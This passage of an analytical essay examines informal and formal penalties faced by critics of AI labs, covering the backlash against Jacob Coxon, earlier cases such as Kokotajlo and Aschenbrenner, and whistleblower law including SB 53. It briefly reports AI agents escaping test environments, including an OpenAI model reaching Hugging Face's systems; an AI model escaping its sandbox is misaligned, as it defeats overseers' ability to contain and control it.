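But even Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was fairly gentle in places. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed him, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" and thought that no private company could do this safely. An employee can agree with that and still think well of their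 colleagues.

Mara's colleagues would have had a harder choice. If her post about the unfinished safety tests was right, someone approved the release and someone else may have failed to object. A colleague who supported her would be saying that people they both know did something wrong. Coxon's reception shows that a current employee can publicly share a critic's fears without an obvious penalty, but it offers Mara much less reassurance because hardly anyone at Anthropic said publicly that the company had misbehaved.

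### How colleagues have treated them since

No public report describes Anthropic or OpenAI penalizing anyone for agreeing with Coxon. Two days after the thread, Newton described Hubinger as still leading alignment science. After Amodei's interview, any manager at Anthropic would have found it awkward to discipline someone for saying much the same thing. Ramkumar thought it remarkable that colleagues had backed Coxon when they could have distanced themselves, and Lambert noted that established researchers who knew Coxon had supported him.

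Neither Coxon nor the people who agreed with him seem to have said publicly how their colleagues treated them afterwards. Coxon has given interviews about the danger of AI and his reasons for leaving, while strangers attacked his character and understated how long he had worked at Anthropic. None of the coverage reports whether he lost friends.

He also had less to lose at Anthropic than many critics would. He had been there for four months, a short time to make close friends, and he said he was leaving the industry, so he may not need his former colleagues' recommendations. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI, so when he wrote that people there had not grasped the stakes, he was judging colleagues he had worked with for much longer. Few of them have answered him in public.

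## Online attacks from accelerationists and supporters of the industry

Far more strangers than colleagues responded to Jacob Coxon. Many were frightened or sympathetic. Others mocked him or looked up who had once given him money, and Elon Musk wrote of a "psy op", a military term for manipulating what people believe. Such attackers don't need any connection to a critic, so an engineer with no friends in effective altruism (EA) or the rationalist community can still become a target.

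### Why accelerationists see critics as opponents

Accelerationists think that technology has done more for human welfare than anything else, and that AI will do more still. Some, such as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, also argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. Most supporters don't need the physics argument to favour acceleration, because they can support it simply on the belief that faster progress saves lives.

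In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed enemies, including existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management, and trust and safety. Several of these are names of jobs or departments at technology companies, so his list included people who already worked in the industry. Andreessen said the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but it is hard to stay friendly towards people while describing the result of their ideas as murder.

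His claim rests on the number of people who die each year, which is about 60 million. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. People who fear extinction can reply that, with about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a delay would cut that chance at all. Accelerationists tend to think it wouldn't, either because they consider the danger imaginary or because they expect China to carry on regardless.

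Andreessen had given another reason for distrusting critics a few months earlier, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who sincerely wanted alcohol banned in the United States, and the companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers who got rich from the ban. On this view, even sincere critics help large companies keep smaller rivals out. He also thought many critics had a financial interest in their position, because AI safety experts were "paid to be doomers".

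Accelerationists can tell the public that an outside campaigner doesn't understand the technology. They can't easily say that about an employee who criticizes a lab after spending three years building the technology there, so they are more likely to question the employee's motives.

### Four kinds of response

Some responses address only a critic's claim. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, written the day after Coxon resigned, Moody (2026) objected to calling AI agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person. A critic loses nothing from this kind of rebuttal, even if it is correct and a little rude.

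Ridicule makes the critic look foolish without showing that the claim is wrong. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* recommended reading his main warning aloud at a campfire with a flashlight under the chin, though it also explained his argument fairly. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting", he told TIME that the word was "kind of insane", since the companies' own chief executives say much the same.

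People who attack a critic's motives or funding are suggesting a reason the critic might make a claim whether or not it is true. Harassment and threats, such as repeated abuse, publishing a home address, and warnings of violence, need not address the claim at all, and they can do harm even if nobody believes them.

Ridicule, attacks on motive, and harassment are informal sanctions only if they harm the critic, and a stranger's joke usually does little harm. Posts can also be hard to classify. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Experience is relevant to a claim about what goes on inside a lab, so this was partly a rebuttal. It was also misleading, because it understated Coxon's time at Anthropic and left out his years at OpenAI. Osterhout shows that Bremmer's reply had about 20,000 views, while Evan Hubinger's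 reply in support of Coxon had 42 million.

### Earlier targets inside and outside the labs

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In December 2020, after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models, she said Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. In the weeks that followed, trolls and fake accounts sent racist and obscene messages to her and to people who defended her. She and her supporters also accused two men who posted under their own names of harassing them, and Twitter temporarily suspended one of the men.

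Accelerationism was not yet a movement when Gebru criticized Google, and her complaints were about bias, environmental impact and how the company treated its staff, not extinction. Her case shows that strangers will also harass a former employee over criticism unrelated to extinction. Much of the abuse was about her being a Black woman, so a white man who made the same complaints might have received much less. But more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and a year later she opened her own research institute with $3.7 million from foundations.

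The next big wave of attacks came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Of the four directors who voted to remove him, only Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Helen Toner was at a Georgetown University research centre, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora. The board's statement did not mention AI risk, but attackers focused on Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of EA could have set back the benefits of AI.

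This was an attack on motive, and the board had made it easier by giving no examples of what Altman had done wrong, since people with no evidence to argue about will probably argue about the accusers. Toner kept her job at her centre and became its interim head in 2025. Sutskever raised $1 billion for a new company within a year. Neither is a good guide to what would happen to an ordinary employee, who can complain about a chief executive but doesn't have a director's power to dismiss one.

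### Who got the blame for the attacks on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on a Friday in 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Two days later, police arrested two more people outside the house, one of whom had reportedly fired a gun. Nobody was hurt. The suspect in the first attack was a 20-year-old man who had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there.

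Some commentators blamed "doomers" for the violence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* is a typical example. It names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligence, and asks why anyone who really expects extinction would stop at writing articles. It argues that such a large threat would seem to justify almost any action to prevent it. It accepts that PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, sincerely condemned the violence, but predicts that their beliefs will keep leading to more.

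Investigators had not confirmed a motive when the article appeared, and the article's argument is weak. A person can expect a catastrophe and still think that burning down a gate is wrong and wouldn't prevent it. Andreessen would also be at fault by the same reasoning. If delaying AI is a form of murder, as he claims, somebody might conclude that violence against those who delay it is justified, yet hardly anyone holds him responsible for that conclusion. The article also cites, as an example of the dangerous ideology, a 2023 statement that Altman himself signed comparing the risk from AI with nuclear war.

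At least some of the violent talk online that appeared to come from AI doomers may have come from their opponents. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog called the Midas Project, connected an X account named "John Doomer" to Build American AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Build American AI is the sister organization of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit) financed by AI investors and executives. Two weeks before the first attack, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". One fake account doesn't show that all the violent posts were fake, but anyone who cited its posts as evidence that doomers are dangerous would have been quoting someone linked to the doomers' opponents.

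Campaigners and authors got the blame, and there is no sign that any of the suspects had worked at a lab. The accusation could easily spread to employees, though, because by the article's reasoning, Hubinger's public warnings about extinction would also encourage violence.

### Musk, Thayer and the first minutes of Coxon's thread

Musk made his remark about a psy op in reply to Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities and donors. Thayer thought Coxon's thread was the start of a sophisticated and well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out Thayer's evidence. People who warn about extinction had shared the thread in its first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. Many of them belonged to networks supported by Coefficient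 Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finance those two funders, had invested in Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders was also about to propose a strict law against superintelligence.

The investments are real, and most of the members of Congress who responded were Democrats. Coxon also quite likely had help at the start. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to share the thread, and notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert concedes that this looks like a well-run media campaign, but he calls it opportunistic and doesn't think it was a conspiracy.

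Thayer's strongest evidence does little to show that the thread was planned, because he would have found roughly the same pattern either way. The people most likely to share a warning about extinction in its first minutes already worry about extinction, and Coefficient funds so much of the field that a random handful of AI safety accounts would probably include several with some connection to it. Payments, instructions or a contract would be better evidence, but he does not seem to have published any.

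Early sharing can also matter a great deal even if nobody planned it. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done instead of relying on their own judgement. A cascade can start for a trivial reason, such as which accounts happened to share a post first. Obsolete argues that no paid campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a fair point about buying popularity, but it doesn't rule out a small organized push that got lucky.

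The accusers also disagreed about who was supposed to benefit. Some thought the warning was advertising for Anthropic, reasoning that fear excites investors and leads to regulation that only large companies can afford. Thayer thought the aim was to regulate AI out of existence, which would presumably ruin Anthropic too. Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence doesn't fit the first theory, though a modest licensing law might.

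Coxon responded to the charge of profiteering by telling Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That rules out the simplest version of the charge, that he talked up the company to make his own shares more valuable, but not other rewards such as fame. He told Wired that his thread spread because of its timing, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments.

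Musk, who owns a frontier lab, wrote that somebody had prepared the groundwork for a long time and that the thread was "just the match that lit the fire", though he stopped short of calling Coxon a fake. Two days later, he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, but this did little to retract his earlier remark. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that the danger was real and the campaign was organized.

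The accusation about funding also long predated Coxon's thread. In November 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. An Ipsos survey with these figures also found about 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Open Philanthropy spends far less in those two countries, so its money is unlikely to explain the gap. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and achieve its benefits. By June 2026, Fortune was calling Sacks a former AI czar, so he no longer spoke for the White House when Coxon resigned, though others could still repeat his accusation.

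### Coxon's past in effective altruism

Ben Goertzel has worked for decades to build AI with humanlike general intelligence and helped to popularize the term AGI. A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was already a committed doomer when he joined the labs and then chose his moment to denounce them. He said the press was wrong to portray Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by what he was building.

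Goertzel cited two main pieces of evidence. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to use technology in politics. The college has reportedly received EA grants. In 2022, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, awarded Coxon a scholarship of $20,159. The scholarship programme existed, but the amount comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel admits that it is "online gossip at this point" because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. Thayer works for the same centre, so readers might mistake the two men's claims for independent findings, although part of the evidence came from one source.

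Even if both facts are right, Goertzel's conclusion is a guess. He connects them with 80,000 Hours' long-standing advice to join a lab and change it from within. Coxon may have followed that advice, or he may have wanted an interesting and very well-paid job in a field he already knew about. He spent three years making models more capable, which does not fit well with a plan to stop them. Goertzel concedes that Coxon is technically very good and that his fears seem "heartfelt".

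If Coxon had moved in EA circles for years, he did not discover the danger at work, and readers might reasonably give his conversion less weight. He does not seem to have publicly answered the claim about the scholarship, but he has been open about his plans. He told TIME that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar work. Goertzel took this as proof of an agenda, but it is a fairly natural next step for someone who has just said publicly that AI may kill everyone.

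### The report about a public relations firm

On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to the publication's summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, Coxon had earlier insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organization. One source also said the firm had booked interviews in advance for the author Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

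The sources were unnamed, though according to the summary, one had direct knowledge. If they are right about Soares, the firm knew what was coming, which is a stronger claim than Lambert's guess about group chats. That still wouldn't show that the firm or its clients persuaded Coxon to resign or told him what to write.

His denial is more serious. He may have made it before the firm began working for him, in which case both statements could be true. Someone who wakes up to hundreds of interview requests has an obvious reason to hire help. He may also have thought that arranging interviews didn't count as working together. But if the firm was already helping him when he denied it, he misled people about something they had a right to ask about, and peers could fairly trust him a little less. Coxon does not seem to have responded to the report publicly in detail.

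Other outlets soon simplified the story. At the conservative site RedState, Ben Smith's (2026) *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and called unnamed sources "receipts". The quotation marks are somewhat justified, because Coxon himself acknowledged that he hadn't revealed any secrets, but the word "receipts" is less justified.

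### Who took part in the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety with the "woke left", and criticizing the testing group METR. All nine were already circulating before Coxon resigned and became much more common just afterward.

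Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future and similar political groups, the White House, or the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Johnston concluded that the accusers are as open to the charge of running an organized influence campaign as the people they accuse.

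Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as Thayer's. People in the same political camp often post the same arguments in the same week without being told to, and Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing this view, so his sample can't show how common it was among X users. He also campaigns against the companies, and his own work was part of the dispute. He acknowledges that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known connection with the industry.

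An earlier case offers firmer evidence of organized deception. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, received questions from a reporter called Michael Chen but found no sign that anyone by that name worked for the publication. According to Tom's Hardware, the publication's website contained software for automated interviews, and Johnston traced links from the site to Leading the Future. The super PAC said that a contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. Calvin is an activist, not the kind of critic that Coxon is, but someone could use the same method on a former employee.

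Some of Coxon's attackers did not support the industry. Sceptics such as the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis think that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI can do and distracts people from the harm it already does. They think a researcher who says his former employer may build something godlike is advertising the company, even if he means to condemn it. Johnston found a few left-wing commentators making the same argument. A critic like Coxon can therefore be accused of working on the industry's behalf as well as of wanting to destroy it.

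### What strangers' hostility costs a critic

Lambert thinks many people scapegoated Coxon, using his personal circumstances and details of his X account. But there is no sign that any researchers who had backed him changed their minds because of Musk or Thayer. People in AI safety had heard most of the accusations before, often about themselves. For example, safety researchers who once had grants from Coefficient are unlikely to think less of Coxon for having had one.

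Hostility from an opposing camp may even raise a critic's standing among peers, who may take it as a sign that the critic said something important or feel they ought to defend one of their own. This probably helps most when the peers already distrust the attackers. It wouldn't help Mara, the engineer in the hypothetical case, if her peers were mostly engineers who admire Musk.

An accurate accusation is more dangerous than a wild one because peers may believe it. If Coxon turned out to have lied about the public relations firm, his friends in AI safety would have more reason to mind than accelerationists, who didn't trust him anyway. An attack can also reach people who have never heard of the critic. An employer who searches for Mara's name may read only the posts calling her a doomer and not learn that she had complained about unfinished tests. Lambert expects this confusion to get worse,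 as more accelerationists dismiss every safety concern as part of the same delusion.

Coxon doesn't seem to have lost work. Gizmodo expected him to have more choices than before, and he has mentioned independent commentary and a job at an auditing body. But he was unusually famous, and the people who might employ him for such work are unlikely to be accelerationists. The same posts could do more harm to the job prospects of a former employee who wanted to join a startup backed by Andreessen's firm.

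No public report seems to describe threats against Coxon, but he may have received some, since people often keep threats private on police advice or to avoid encouraging more. The size of his audience alone makes some threats likely. If one view in 100,000 led to a hostile message, and one hostile message in 500 contained a threat, a post with 169 million views would bring about 1,700 hostile messages and three threats. These rates are invented to illustrate how a critic could receive frightening messages even if nearly everyone who read the post was decent about it.

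Scientists who spoke publicly about Covid-19 offer a rough comparison. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 of them, about 15% reported death threats and 22% reported threats of physical or sexual violence. Those attacked most often were the most likely to say that the experience had made them less willing to speak to the media. Scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly than AI had by then. Still, the survey shows that strangers can discourage experts from speaking even when those experts keep their jobs and their colleagues' respect.

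### Whether it is fair to investigate a critic's ties

Coxon asked the public to trust his judgement on a question that could affect everyone, and he wanted governments to act on that judgement. People who can't check a claim reasonably want to know who paid for the speaker's education, who arranges the interviews and what the speaker hopes to do next. Newspapers ask the same about scientists who defend tobacco or oil companies. It would be strange to exempt critics who seem sincere, since sincere people can be biased too.

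Ian Duncan makes a careful version of this argument in an essay that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). He accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but objects that the people who assess AI's dangers and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 who know one another, with no proper rules about conflicts of interest. He wants compulsory disclosure, outside supervision and independent checks of important findings. These measures would apply to everybody, including the labs, and would not require anyone to search through a critic's old scholarships. But the essay also dwells on the rationalist community's sex lives and on killings linked to a violent offshoot, which have nothing to do with whether Coxon is right.

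Whether Coxon's connections matter depends on the claim. He said that people at the labs privately fear AI could kill everyone. Several colleagues confirmed this under their own names, so it makes no difference who paid for his studies. He also said that the companies were acting irresponsibly. That claim relied more on his own judgement, which a past in EA might have influenced, and readers are entitled to take that into account. Most of his attackers treated his connections as a reason to dismiss both claims.

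The main objection to scrutinizing critics' personal and professional ties is that it discourages accurate critics as well as dishonest ones. Almost everyone who has worked in AI safety has had a grant, a flatmate or a conference ticket that an opponent could make look suspicious. An employee with a sound complaint and ordinary ties of this kind would know that strangers might search through them, and that a correct answer would reach fewer people than the accusation. Employees without such ties would have less to fear, but might also know less about the subject.

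Disclosure could reduce the problem. If Coxon had mentioned the scholarship and any outside help in his first thread, his opponents would have had nothing to expose, and most readers would probably not have cared. But he would also have given them material to use against him on the first day, and a post that begins with a list of former funders is less likely to reach 169 million people.

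## How informal sanctions compare with formal employment risk

Strangers and former friends can make a critic's life unpleasant, but only an employer can stop the salary, cancel shares or sue for breach of an employment contract. These formal risks are unusually large at the frontier labs because much of employees' pay is equity. New employees typically receive shares, or similar equity, that vest in stages. People who leave normally keep what has vested and lose the rest.

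### What critics have risked at OpenAI and Anthropic

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he could lose his vested shares if he refused to sign the company's standard exit paperwork, which included a promise not to disparage it. According to the NZ Herald, he valued the shares at about $1.7 million, somewhat less than the figure in TIME. In a LessWrong thread by simeon_c about whether funders could reward him, Kokotajlo guessed that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By those figures, losing them would have left his family with at most about $300,000.

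Although he refused to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He wrote in the thread that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about them, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. By later accounts, Kokotajlo kept his shares. If their value followed OpenAI's valuation, which rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, they would have been worth almost $10 million by then, or less if new investors diluted them. So his refusal may have cost him nothing, but when he refused, he expected to lose most of what his family owned.

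Keeping shares in a private company is also of limited use if the company decides who may sell them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had capped current employees at $10 million in past share sales and some former employees at $2 million. The company then promised to treat both groups alike.

Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job before he had criticized OpenAI in public. The company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and that he had shown it to some of the directors after a security incident. He said the company gave him a warning and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He also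 said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed much of his account. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI*, thought the breach seemed technical and harmless. He allowed that OpenAI might have had no choice, since people are reluctant to discuss exactly what somebody leaked. Aschenbrenner may have broken a real rule, and managers may also have enforced it strictly because he had annoyed them. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated less troublesome employees who shared similar documents to tell whether this happened.

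Aschenbrenner's case suggests that internal criticism can also put a researcher's job at risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had recommended memos over public statements, partly because they do less damage to a researcher's influence. Aschenbrenner's memo stayed within the company, but he believes he lost his job because of it. He also said he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it would have required him to sign away his freedom to speak.

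OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 under similarly disputed circumstances. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because an unrelated complaint about an employee can arrive soon after they raise a sound objection.

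Jacob Coxon was certain to lose his Anthropic shares when he resigned, whether or not he criticized the company. He told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. Giving them up is some evidence that he was sincere about leaving, whereas Kokotajlo could have left and kept his shares by agreeing to say nothing bad about OpenAI. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly. There are no reports that OpenAI has tried to take it back.

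Joshua Achiam publicly criticized OpenAI while he still worked there as head of mission alignment. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about AI regulation. Achiam responded, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that this didn't seem great, and warned that the company must not become a frightening power.

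OpenAI did not dismiss Achiam. In February 2026 it disbanded his small team and gave him the new title of chief futurist, which the company described as routine reorganization. The change could have been a promotion, a polite way of moving him aside, or a decision unrelated to his post from four months earlier. Achiam was better placed than most employees to speak, since he was senior and described his role as something like a public advocate. Even so, he thought one fairly mild post might endanger his career.

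### How the two kinds of cost differ

| | Formal employment risk | Informal sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | The employer | Friends, peers, funders or strangers |
| How visible it is | The critic nearly always knows about it | Online abuse is obvious, but a critic may never notice lost trust |
| How easy it is to prove | The act is easy to prove and the motive is hard | Often both are hard, except in online attacks |
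| How long it lasts | Until the next job for lost pay, and permanently for cancelled shares | From a few days for ridicule to many years for a lost friendship |
| Whether anyone can reverse it | The employer or a court can | Each person has to change their own mind |
| Whether law can make it good | Sometimes, if a statute protects the report | Rarely, except for threats, defamation and some harassment |
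| Whether money can make it good | Mostly | It can replace a grant but not a friend |

Many of the differences between formal and informal sanctions come from who imposes them. OpenAI could undo its threat to hundreds of former employees with one change of policy, and journalists knew whom to ask about it. If eight friends stop calling Mara, the engineer in the hypothetical case, she has no one to appeal to, and a newspaper is unlikely to be interested. But she can win her friends back one at a time, whereas a dismissed employee usually can't get back part of a job.

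Other people can sometimes make up for a formal loss. simeon_c thought that repaying everything Kokotajlo had given up might be too much for funders, but that giving him some money would encourage later employees not to sign. One commenter considered raising a substantial part of the sum, and another suggested that paying for a lawsuit might be better. A ruling that OpenAI could not take vested shares would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of a compensation fund, and would not leave OpenAI with the money. Nobody in the thread proposed anything comparable for critics who lose friends.

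### What the law treats as retaliation

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, usually to a government agency or someone inside the company. These laws restrict how employers may treat their workers, but they do not stop friends from cutting off contact or funders from refusing grants.

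In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court considered how serious an employer's act must be to count as illegal retaliation. Sheila White, the only woman in her department at a Tennessee rail yard, complained that her supervisor had harassed her. The railway moved her from driving a forklift to harder and dirtier work on the tracks. After she complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, the railway suspended her without pay for 37 days, though it later reinstated her with back pay.

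The Court ruled for White. It held that retaliation must be "materially adverse", meaning that it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination. The act does not have to affect pay or happen at work. A month without wages can deter a complaint even if the employer pays them later.

The same test excludes most social slights. The Court said that petty slights, minor annoyances and a lack of good manners normally would not deter a reasonable worker, and it cited with approval a legal treatise that counted snubbing by supervisors and coworkers among them. In the Court's example, a supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has usually done nothing unlawful, but excluding the employee from a weekly training lunch that helps people advance could meet the test.

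White's case concerned discrimination, so it would not directly protect Mara's post about unfinished safety tests, but courts have used similar tests under other retaliation laws. If one of those laws covered her, she would probably have no claim against her lab if colleagues stopped inviting her to dinner, but she might have one if her manager dropped her from the meeting where the team assigns projects.

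Surveys by Jane O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the Court, like many people, underestimates the harm of snubs. Judging each slight separately may also miss the effect of a whole team ignoring someone for a year. A reasonable worker who would put up with being left out of one lunch might well keep quiet to avoid being left out of 200.

An employer can be liable when its own act causes colleagues to shun an employee. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at Halliburton, reported the company's accounting to a regulator in confidence. Halliburton then named him as the source in an email telling his colleagues to preserve documents, and some of them began avoiding him. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld his $30,000 award and the finding it depended on, that Halliburton's disclosure of his name was materially adverse.

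California's SB 53 applies more directly to the labs. Its protections took effect on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief but doesn't have to be right.

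The law makes it easier to prove a motive. An employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Judges can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and in deciding whether to, they must consider whether the developer's conduct might frighten other employees into silence. These rules would help an employee in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's if the report qualified for protection. His memo about spies might not have qualified unless he could connect a theft to a catastrophic risk or a legal violation.

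*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies several weaknesses in the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It is not yet clear how broadly courts will read this definition, which might include most people who work on information security or only part of a safety team. Other employees are protected only if they report a violation of law. Contractors are not protected. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

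LawAI also points out that the law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even if the danger is imminent. An employee who reports privately to the attorney general may therefore have legal protection and avoid most social penalties, because colleagues may never find out. An employee who posts the same concern online faces the social penalties and may have no legal protection. Coxon's thread would be a difficult case, since he worked on pretraining, alleged no violation of SB 53 and posted publicly on X.

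LawAI notes that SB 53, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, also does not protect whistleblowers' relatives, and that spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. If a lab employs both partners, one partner's report could endanger the other's job. This formal risk can cause conflict between them before the company has done anything.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would provide broader protection. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry who report violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. As an example, Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had warned the government that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment,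 as one later did when it reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee.

The U.S. Senate bill would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist such a person. Someone who won a case would be entitled to their job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other damage, and no contract could waive these rights. The ban on blacklisting comes closest to covering informal sanctions, but it would apply to employers, so a former colleague who privately advises a friend not to hire Mara would probably be beyond its reach unless he was acting for the lab. The bill would protect reports to officials, members of Congress and people inside the company, but it has no provision for posts on X.

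The bill had seen no action since its referral to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There is no sign that the whistleblower protections had become law by early December.

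Employees also need somewhere useful to report concerns. LawAI observes that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic risks from AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If Congress created such a regulator, employees could warn people able to act, and fewer might feel they had to go public.

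### What happened to whistleblowers in other fields

Nobody has surveyed critics of AI labs, but researchers have asked other whistleblowers about both informal sanctions and formal employment risk. In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe drew on surveys and interviews with several hundred Americans who had seen wrongdoing at work, including some who had not reported it.

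Among the whistleblowers, 69% said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% had received bad performance reviews. Just as many as had lost their jobs or had to retire (69%) said that coworkers had criticized or avoided them. Sixty-four percent believed that employers in their field had blacklisted them, which an individual can rarely verify. Retaliation was worst when the wrongdoing was systematic and part of how the organization made its money. A complaint about how a lab releases its models would fit that description better than a complaint about one manager's expenses.

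These percentages are probably too high for whistleblowers in general. The sample was not random, and people with painful experiences have more reason to take part in a long study about them. An employee whose manager fixed the problem and thanked them has little to tell a researcher, and may not think of what they did as whistleblowing.

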